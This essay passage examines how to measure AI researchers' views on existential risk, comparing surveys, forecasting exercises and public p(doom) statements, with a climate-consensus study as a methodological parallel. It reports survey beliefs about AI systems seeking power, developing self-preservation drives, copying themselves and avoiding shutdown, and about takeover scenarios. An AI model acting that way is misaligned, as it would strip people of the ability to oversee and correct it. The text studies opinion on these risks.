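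Answers to other questions separate claims that public writing often combines. Some respondents read a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a very advanced AI would carry out people's requests literally, even when the result was not what they wanted. According to Grace and colleagues, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Many therefore accepted that the problem was important and hard without making it their priority, which counts as partial disagreement if the target statement is about priority.

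Of the 671 respondents who were asked, 55% attributed other people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. The same view in a blog post would read as dismissal, but the median respondent in this survey gave extinction or disempowerment a 5% or 10% chance. Many respondents must therefore think that the public is worried for bad reasons about something that could still happen.

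Carlsmith's argument about misaligned AI requires some deployed systems to seek power, and the researchers also gave odds on this step. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median estimate below 50%. A respondent who doubts this step may still fear misuse, which the question about future AI advances also covers.

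Surveys that offer only "agree" and "disagree" lose these distinctions. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics whether it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. Someone who puts the chance at 3% could tick either box, depending on whether they consider that plausible. The 64% may include many people who would have given a small but worrying probability if asked for one.

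Survey questions about policy or priority, like statements about them, don't measure p(doom). In 2023, 35% of AI researchers said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster progress. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Opinion may well have shifted, but part of the difference could come from the questions, since the 2023 survey asked which pace would make researchers most optimistic and the new one asked what they favoured.

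MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) announced a study in which 272 specialists from 37 countries ranked AI risks by priority and judged who was most vulnerable to them and who should deal with them. A specialist might rank a risk highly because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or because it would be easy to reduce. A coder who finds a priority list in an essay therefore can't assume that the writer expects the top items to happen.

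### Has the sceptic met the argument?

A p(doom) of 1% can come from someone who has studied and rejected the arguments, or from someone who has never come across them. Severin Field tried to tell these two groups apart in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. The rest of those emailed were chosen less systematically: about 100 PhD students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn connections, and a group of AI safety researchers from the fellowship that supported the study.

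Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown, because these help achieve almost any goal. This idea is central to the argument that misaligned AI would be dangerous.

| Safety term | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
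|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (building AI to want what a wiser humanity would want) | 8% | 77% |

In Field's detailed results, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, though the abstract gives this as the share who had heard of it. Another 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the name, so more than a third had heard of it.

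Experts can also know an argument without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. 43% of these experts were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard term in machine learning, though many of them must use the method.

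Field also asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Their answers clustered into two views, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". In the first, people who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think we could always turn them off and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. In the second, people who expected AI to develop a drive to preserve itself tended to think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

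Each cluster is a set of beliefs that tend to go together, but many people hold some from each. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that those risks are generally overstated. The figures add up to 120%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both. They think the danger is real but exaggerated, which is another case of partial disagreement that neither cluster describes.

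People who knew the AI safety terms were usually more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some people may be sceptical because they don't know the research, not because they reject its premises.

That could be right, but there is little evidence for it. The published occupation percentages are consistent with a total of 86 people, only eight of them safety researchers. About 20 of the 86 would have been familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15% would represent about three people. Safety researchers know the terms from their work, and they also strongly rejected the idea that we can always turn AI off. If seven of them were among the 20, removing them would raise the 15% to about 23%. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was only weakly related to thinking that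 the risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

The direction of causation is also unclear. Learning about AI safety may make people worried, but worried people also have more reason to read about it.

Field tested directly whether reading the arguments changes people's minds. Each respondent read one of four short passages and then rated the statements again. Three passages warned about technology, including one by Stuart Russell on misaligned AI and one from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article on AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. The readings moved people slightly towards concern, if at all, and Field found no statistically clear effect.

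This result is weak evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, in which sceptics only need to hear the case. The passage takes less than five minutes to read, so it can't cover much of the case, and only 87 people continued past it to the final third of the survey. Changing your mind about extinction probably takes months, and it took Aaronson years.

It is useful for coders to record how well a sceptic describes the argument for existential risk. Freddie deBoer rejected a version that Carlsmith doesn't hold, and one of Field's respondents said the top misconception was that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in films. A writer who rejects only the film version has explicitly disagreed with it, but may not have considered the case that worried researchers make.

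### People who already work on the risk

Two older surveys covered people who certainly knew the arguments. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, for each of two reasons. The median answer was 20% for humanity doing too little technical safety research, and 30% for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

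These figures are several times those of AI researchers in general, as expected, since few people devote their careers to a danger they consider negligible. The questions also asked about lost value, so a respondent could count futures in which everyone survives. Many respondents added caveats about how they had interpreted the question, which the medians omit, just as a coder's label omits an essay's qualifications.

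In 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies, a response rate of 56%. They asked respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe from AI had happened and to say which scenario was most likely to have caused it. The scenarios included a superintelligence taking over, a gradual loss of control, war and deliberate misuse. No scenario dominated, and respondents were very unsure of their answers.

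Experts who agree that AI is dangerous can disagree about almost every step leading to a catastrophe. If one of them published an essay calling the superintelligence scenario far-fetched, a coder could easily classify them as a sceptic, even if they thought a war fought with AI might cause human extinction.

### Making people explain and revise

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament whose participants, unlike respondents to an ordinary survey, had to defend their numbers. They estimated several risks to humanity, first alone and then in teams, where they exchanged arguments and could change their answers. Many were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events over a few months or years.

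Grace and colleagues give the median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times that of the superforecasters. It was fairly close to the 5% from Grace's survey, which also counted disempowerment and, in most of its wordings, set no deadline. The interval for the AI experts is wide because few of them took part. The 59 specialists are a combined total for AI, nuclear and biological risk, and only 15 people were general experts on existential risk.

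The superforecasters and the experts still disagreed after months of discussion. They had exchanged reasons and had incentives to persuade each other, so a lack of information is unlikely to explain the whole gap. It is hard to say which group deserves more trust, because superforecasters have proved their skill on questions that resolve quickly, but nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction.

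Josh Rosenberg and colleagues then ran a smaller, more intensive exercise, an adversarial collaboration published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. They brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, ended with a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, ended at 0.12%. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

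The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and wanted ones that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between sceptics and worriers by only about 1 percentage point.

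The groups came much closer when the researchers extended the deadline and widened the definition of disaster. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years by causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. The same sceptics had given about one chance in 800 on the question about 2100. A coder who read a sceptic's essay on the dangers of this century would reasonably record full disagreement and could not know about the 30% estimate.

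## Do public statements match survey answers?

The sceptics' 30% estimate is known only because researchers asked for it. Learning how far public statements differ from survey answers in general requires comparing the two among similar people, which few have tried. The most direct comparison for AI is about when human-level AI will arrive and doesn't measure views on existential risk.

### Predicted dates in statements and surveys

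By 2012, MIRI had commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to collect public predictions of when AI would match human abilities. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala categorised the predictions and used them in papers published in 2012 and 2014. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the group behind the Expert Survey on Progress in AI later edited the collection, deleting duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, predictions that weren't about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added some missing predictions. The edited version has 65, down from 95.

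Most speakers hadn't named a year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of existing. AI Impacts therefore converted each statement into one or both of two dates: the year after which the speaker implied AI was more likely than not to exist, and the year before which they implied it was less likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both dates, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gives 2080 for the second date only. The median was 2037 for the first date and 2033 for the second. Armstrong and Sotala's conversion rule gives a median of 2030 for the edited dataset, so the choice of rule alone moved the median by up to seven years.

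AI Impacts also sorted the speakers into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and others. In predictions made since 2000, AGI researchers had a median of 2033 and other AI researchers 2051. Because these groups differed so much, AI Impacts compared each of seven surveys with statements by similar people:

| Survey | Main participants | Median in survey | Median in similar statements | Difference in years |
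|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel | AI researchers | 2062 | 2051 | +11 |
| Kruel | AGI researchers | 2031 | 2033 | −2 |
| AGI-09 | AGI researchers | 2040 | 2033 | +7 |
| FHI | AGI researchers and others | 2050 | 2033–2062 | in range |
| Klein | Futurists and others | 2050 | 2030–2062 | in range |
| AI@50 | AI researchers and others | 2056 | 2051–2062 | in range |
| Bainbridge | Others | 2085 | 2062 | +23 |

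In the four surveys with a single figure to compare, respondents gave dates about ten years later on average than those in public statements. AI Impacts describes the gap as roughly a decade, within a range of zero to two decades.

The largest difference in the table is doubtful. AI Impacts compares the Bainbridge survey with a median of 2062 for "others", but the same page also gives that group's median since 2000 as 2101. For AI and AGI researchers, it used the medians since 2000. If it had done the same for "others", the Bainbridge date would be 16 years earlier than the statements instead of 23 years later, and the average difference across the four surveys would be zero. Neither median is very reliable, because that group has only six people since 2000.

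AI Impacts calls its comparison rough. It did not try to control for most variables, looked only briefly at who took part in the surveys, and included Kruel's interviews in both sets because they fall between surveys and statements. The comparison could also hide part of a real gap, because the dates recorded for public statements can be later than the speakers believed. Survey respondents often gave the year in which they thought the chance would reach 50%, whereas someone who said in public that AI would exist by 2060 might have expected it by 2030.

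Armstrong and Sotala also found later predicted dates in surveys than in public statements, but all their survey data came from 1973, while most of the statements came from recent decades. AI Impacts argues that the circumstances were too different for the comparison to show much about surveys and statements in particular. It adds that very early public predictions were, if anything, more optimistic than later ones, so comparing surveys and statements from the same period would have shown a larger gap, though the sample is very small.

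AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives five reasons why early dates for human-level AI might be over-represented in public statements. People tend to state beliefs that they think others don't share, which is perhaps why "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work". Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years also has more reason to talk about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. Collectors can add to the bias by recording only one side of a disagreement. Ray Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test, by passing for a person in conversation, by 2029, and the original dataset recorded only Kurzweil's side as a prediction. Even a careful collector will miss someone who expects AI in 2080 and so doesn't mention it in a book about 2050. Finally, people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become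 AI researchers.

Surveys should reduce the first four biases, because people answer whether or not they have something surprising to say. They don't reduce the last one, because a survey of AI researchers goes to the same optimists.

None of this provides a correction for p(doom), because when someone expects AI to arrive doesn't determine whether they think it will kill everyone. Some of the explanations may also apply to p(doom), but they don't all favour the same side. Fear gives people a reason to write about extinction, but if people prefer to say what others don't believe, a sceptic with worried colleagues also has a reason to write.

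### What more than 4,000 researchers worry about most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) examined whether public debate about AI represents researchers' opinions. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI-related papers online between January 2020 and February 2024, then emailed a random sample of 99,516, offering no payment. The survey ran for a month in the summer of 2024, so the answers were more than a year and a half old when the paper came out in March 2026.

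The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. The final dataset includes 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. AI Impacts was probably referring to this survey when it cited another survey's 4% response rate in defence of its own. About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the survey was available only in English.

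One survey question was, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers tried to sort the 3,718 answers with topic-modelling software, found it unhelpful and coded them by hand, giving each answer up to three codes. Existential risk came sixteenth, at 3.4%. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) were the most common worries.

Several other categories were close to existential risk:

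| Category | Share of answers | What one respondent wrote about |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | High-stakes decisions by AI that may not share our interests |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Rogue AI and human extinction |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | AGI |
| Safety | 1.6% | The approach of AGI before we are ready |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | People losing power as AI becomes more capable |

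The last of these answers would also fit Grace and colleagues' survey question, which included disempowerment. The five categories would total 12% if nobody's answer fell into more than one. That total overstates concern about existential risk, since a person can worry about alignment without fearing a catastrophe, but it shows how much the 3.4% depends on how the coders divided the answers into categories. O'Donovan and colleagues report no inter-coder agreement, so it is unclear whether other coders would have divided them the same way.

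The question also asked only for the biggest worry. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 58% of those who answered the five-outcome question gave an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 5% chance. Both results can be right, because a researcher who puts extinction at 5% and thinks a flood of fake news is certain could name fake news as the bigger worry. Someone else could name extinction because it would be so terrible, while considering it very unlikely.

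Karanam answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not", which goes further than the data allow. Later in the article, Karanam, who did most of the coding, is more careful and says the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". A larger group worried about whether people could control or align future AI, and worry about existential risk was about equally common in universities and in industry.

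O'Donovan and colleagues say that a few powerful voices dominate public debate and draw attention to extreme promises and threats. They made the same complaint in the survey's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025). Tech Brew (2025) quoted their view that the range of opinion among researchers was being "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

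The survey answers measure researchers' opinions rather than the public debate. The closest measurement of the debate comes from Allaham and colleagues' study of news articles published up to October 2024, in which existential risk made up 3.5% of the negative impacts of AI. Almost the same share of researchers, 3.4%, named it as their biggest worry. The match may be a coincidence, since listing every harm in an article is a different task from naming one worry, but it provides no evidence that extinction took up an outsized share of the news. Extinction could still have received an outsized share of attention, because a count of articles treats a small item in a regional newspaper the same as an interview that millions of people watch.

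The researchers and the public differed more about benefits than about harms. Eighty-seven percent of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the UK public in a 2023 survey. But both groups put disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime at the top when choosing from a list of possible harms.

Some common combinations of opinion would also be hard to guess from a debate between enthusiasts and doomsayers. About half of the researchers (51%) thought AGI was inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%) and to want AI developed as quickly as possible. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and others, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share of the public.

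### How a remark becomes a p(doom)

Readers who want to know what experts think often find a list of p(doom) figures before they find a survey. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, publishes a *List of p(doom) values* with figures for 22 named people and a few groups. It links each figure to its source and warns that people define doom differently and often give no time horizon.

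A person generally has to be well known and to have said something that sounds like an estimate to get onto such a list. That favours people who talk about the risk for a living, including PauseAI's own founder. Most of the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey would have no chance of appearing, however carefully they had thought about their answers.

Turning a person's public statements into a single number can lose part of their view, as it would with Geoffrey Hinton. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives his estimate as 10–20%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him putting the risk at "more than 50 percent" in 2024. Both figures are genuine, because Hinton's personal impression was above 50%, but his overall estimate, which took other people's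 opinions into account, was 10–20%. PauseAI also lists his remark that a good outcome for humanity was "Kinda 50-50". Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

Paul Christiano, a researcher who formerly led alignment at OpenAI, gave separate probabilities for several kinds of disaster. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* sets them out:

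- AI takes over: 22%.
- Most people die because of an AI takeover: 11%.
- Most people die for other reasons connected with building AI, such as a more destructive war: 9%.
- Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI: 46%.

The 46% includes 22% for takeover, 9% for other deaths and 15% for other ways of ruining the future, such as a permanent dystopia. Christiano's estimate is usually quoted as 50%, a fair rounding of this broadest figure. But anyone who reads the 50% as the probability that most people die will get a number two and a half times Christiano's estimate of 20% (11% from takeover and 9% from other causes). Grace and colleagues' question about extinction or severe disempowerment would probably cover takeover and the other deaths, which total 31%.

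Other conversions are looser. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%, assuming that very powerful AI was developed soon. A volunteer-edited online list records this as a p(doom) of 10–90%, although Karnofsky was describing which opinions he found overconfident. Axios reports that Yann LeCun called doom a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust, and PauseAI reports that he called it less likely than an asteroid. Neither remark contains a number, but the list gives "<0.01%". The list also dates an estimate by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, to May 2025, but according to TIME the estimate comes from a 2011 interview on LessWrong.

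The people on these lists are much more worried than typical survey respondents. PauseAI ranks its entries from highest to lowest probability, and 19 of the 22 people rank above machine-learning researchers as a group. Only Vitalik Buterin, Nate Silver and LeCun rank below them. PauseAI used the researchers' mean estimate, and the researchers' median of 5–10% would have put them even lower.

The volunteers' list had 39 people by November 2026, two of whom had said only that the risk was above zero. If we take the midpoint of each range for the other 37, and read "more than 80%" as 80%, the median is 20%. That is four times the 5% that Grace and colleagues found when they asked about future AI advances. It is much closer to the medians of 20% and 30% in the 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, which makes sense because many people on the list do that work.

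A list like this is useful for finding out what Hinton or Christiano has said, provided the reader follows the link, but its median mostly reflects the compiler's choices.

### When the worried write more, and when they write less

Selection can greatly distort a sample of writers. Suppose 30 people in a group of 100 are worried about AI existential risk. If 40% of the worried people and 10% of the others write about it, the group produces 12 worried writers and 7 who are not worried. Anyone who codes all 19 correctly will find that 63% are worried, more than twice the share in the whole group.

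Opposite rates of speaking reverse the bias:

| Worried people who write | Others who write | Worried writers | Other writers | Worried share of writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 12 | 7 | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| 10% | 40% | 3 | 28 | 10% |

Collecting more blogs would not help, because a group of 100,000 people with the same rates would give the same percentages. A coder needs to know how much more often one side speaks than the other. In odds form:

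odds that a writer is worried = odds that anyone in the group is worried × (speaking rate of the worried ÷ speaking rate of the others)

In the first row, the odds that someone in the group is worried are 30 to 70. The worried are four times as likely to write, so the odds among writers are 120 to 70, or 12 to 7. The formula can also be used to estimate the share of the whole group that is worried from the share among writers. If 63% of writers are worried, and we know only that neither side is more than four times as likely to write as the other, the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 87%.

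For AI risk, there are reasons to expect bias in either direction. People who fear a catastrophe have a motive to warn others, and some work for organisations that pay them to do it. But they may also keep quiet. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says in its preamble that it can be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement is meant to overcome this obstacle. Demaree's bloggers had other reasons for silence, such as feeling that they had nothing clever to add.

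People who do speak may also soften what they say. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forum post about Carlsmith's report, argued that published estimates used to be lower than specialists' private ones. In 2017, the careers charity 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe catastrophe within 100 years at 1–10%. According to the commenter, more than 80% of specialists at the time put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%. That figure comes from private correspondence, so nobody else can check it. If it's right, a coder who read only what the field published would have underestimated how worried specialists were.

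The rate at which people speak publicly can also change quickly. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then publicly put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Many people were shocked that AI researchers would say such things, although surveys had been recording similar answers for years. In the invented group, if the share of worried people who write rises from 10% to 40% while the share of others who write stays at 10%, the worried share of writers rises from 30% to 63%. A coder who followed only the writers would report a large shift in opinion, even though nobody had changed their mind.

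### When authors code their own papers

For AI risk, no study seems to have coded a large set of texts and then asked the writers to code the same texts themselves. Climate researchers have done this. For *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, published in 2013, John Cook and colleagues collected 11,944 abstracts, the short summaries at the start of scientific papers, which mentioned "global warming" or "global climate change". Volunteers placed each one in one of seven categories:

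1. Explicit endorsement of human-caused warming, stating that people are the main cause
2. Explicit endorsement that doesn't say how much warming people cause
3. Implied endorsement
4. No position, or uncertain
5. Implied rejection
6. Explicit rejection without a figure
7. Explicit rejection, stating that people cause less than half of the warming

Two volunteers rated each abstract without seeing who had written it. They disagreed about the level of endorsement in 33% of cases at first and in 16% after comparing their reasons, and a third person settled the rest. Of the abstracts, 66.4% expressed no position on human-caused warming, 32.6% endorsed it, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% were uncertain. Among those that expressed a position, 97.1% endorsed human-caused warming.

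Cook and colleagues also emailed 8,547 of the papers' authors and asked them to rate their own work on the same scale. About 14% replied, which provided both kinds of rating for 2,142 papers:

| Position | Readers' rating of the abstract | Authors' rating of the whole paper |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses human-caused warming | 36.9% | 62.7% |
| No position or undecided | 62.5% | 35.5% |
| Rejects it | 0.6% | 1.8% |

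According to their authors, more than a quarter of the papers took a position that the volunteers had not found in the abstract. Part of the difference must be due to length, since the authors were rating whole papers and the volunteers had only a paragraph or so. But among papers with a position, the authors rated 97.2% as endorsing human-caused warming, almost exactly the volunteers' figure for the full set of abstracts.

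The economist Richard Tol attacked the study in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (2014), arguing that the sample was unrepresentative and that most of the papers were about the effects of warming or policies to reduce it, so they were no evidence about its causes. Tol also pointed out that 63% of the volunteers' ratings differed from the authors' ratings of the same papers, with a kappa of only 0.10. Correcting for an estimated rate of rating errors, Tol lowered the estimated consensus from 98% to 91%, but had no doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supports human-caused warming.

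Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014), in *24 Critical Errors in Tol (2014)*, replied that this correction assumed the same pattern of errors in every category and would turn 293 abstracts with no position into rejections. When the volunteers had revised such ratings, 98% of the changes were to endorsement and 2% to rejection. A correction based on those changes gives 97.2%. They also note that Tol identified none of the roughly 300 extra rejections.

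The reply is convincing about the 91%, but it doesn't show that the individual ratings are reliable. By Tol's count, only 0.7% of them were on the opposite side from the author's own rating, so nearly all the mismatches were about whether a paper took a position, or how strongly. GPT-5.6 made the same kind of mistake when it coded Chinese conversations. A study can therefore get the balance between two sides about right and still be unreliable about what any one author thinks.

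Climate scientists have little reason to repeat in every abstract that people cause warming, so most of those who leave it out still agree. It would be risky to assume the same for AI. A machine-learning researcher who never mentions extinction may think the risk is obvious, absurd or somebody else's subject. The only way to find out is to ask, as Cook and colleagues did with climate scientists.

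### Where a gap can come from

Public statements and survey answers can differ for four reasons: who is speaking, what they choose to say, what they were asked, and when. The 20% median on the volunteers' list and the 5% in Grace and colleagues' survey differ in all four ways, so the gap between them doesn't show the effect of any one.

Public statements and survey answers may differ because they come from different people. The list is made up of well-known people, many of whom work on AI risk, while the survey went to authors at leading AI conferences. To isolate this effect, a researcher could give the same questionnaire to people who have written about AI risk and to similar people who haven't. AI Impacts made a rough attempt to remove some of the differences between groups by comparing AGI researchers with AGI researchers, and a gap of only a few years in either direction remained.

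People leave out of their public writing what seems obvious, embarrassing or off the subject. Measuring this requires comparing what each person writes with what the same person says in private. Cook and colleagues came closest to doing this, but they compared abstracts with whole papers.

A person's public statements and survey answers can differ because the questions differ. Christiano's answers range from 11% to 46%, depending on what counts as doom. In Grace and colleagues' survey, mentioning loss of control in the question raised the median. Both differences come from the question, not from a change of mind or a different kind of respondent. People speaking publicly often choose their own question and don't always say what it was.

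The survey took place in October 2023, while the list includes estimates from 2011 and from autumn 2026. Scott Aaronson changed his mind between 2017 and 2026, so an old post and a new survey answer from him would differ even if each accurately reported his view at the time. Hubinger's estimate is also hard to compare with the survey because it covers only the next decade, while two of the survey's three direct questions had no deadline.

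One study could separate all four effects. It would take a random sample of researchers and code anything they had published about AI risk in the past few months against a fixed target statement. It would then survey the whole sample, including those who had published nothing, on how far they agreed with that statement. Comparing writers' answers with non-writers' would show the effect of who speaks, and comparing each writer's text with their answer would show what people leave out. Giving random halves of the sample different wordings would measure the effect of the question, and repeating the study a year later would measure the effect of time. The hardest part would be finding enough writers, because few researchers write about AI risk and a 15% response rate would leave even fewer.

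Until somebody does this, the choice of method depends on what a person wants to know:

| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| How many AI researchers accept a particular claim? | A survey of a random sample, with the claim written out |
| What worries them most? | An open-ended question, with at least two people coding the answers |
| Which opinions do readers come across? | Coding of published texts, weighted by the size of their audience |
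| Why does a particular writer disagree? | Close reading, followed by a question to the writer |
| Has opinion changed? | The same question to the same people at different dates |
| What would change a sceptic's mind? | An exercise in which the two sides exchange arguments and look for cruxes |

Public statements are often the only evidence of what someone thought in the past. Researchers can't go back to 2017 to ask Aaronson for a probability, so they have to use a blog post from that time, even if it answers a slightly different question.
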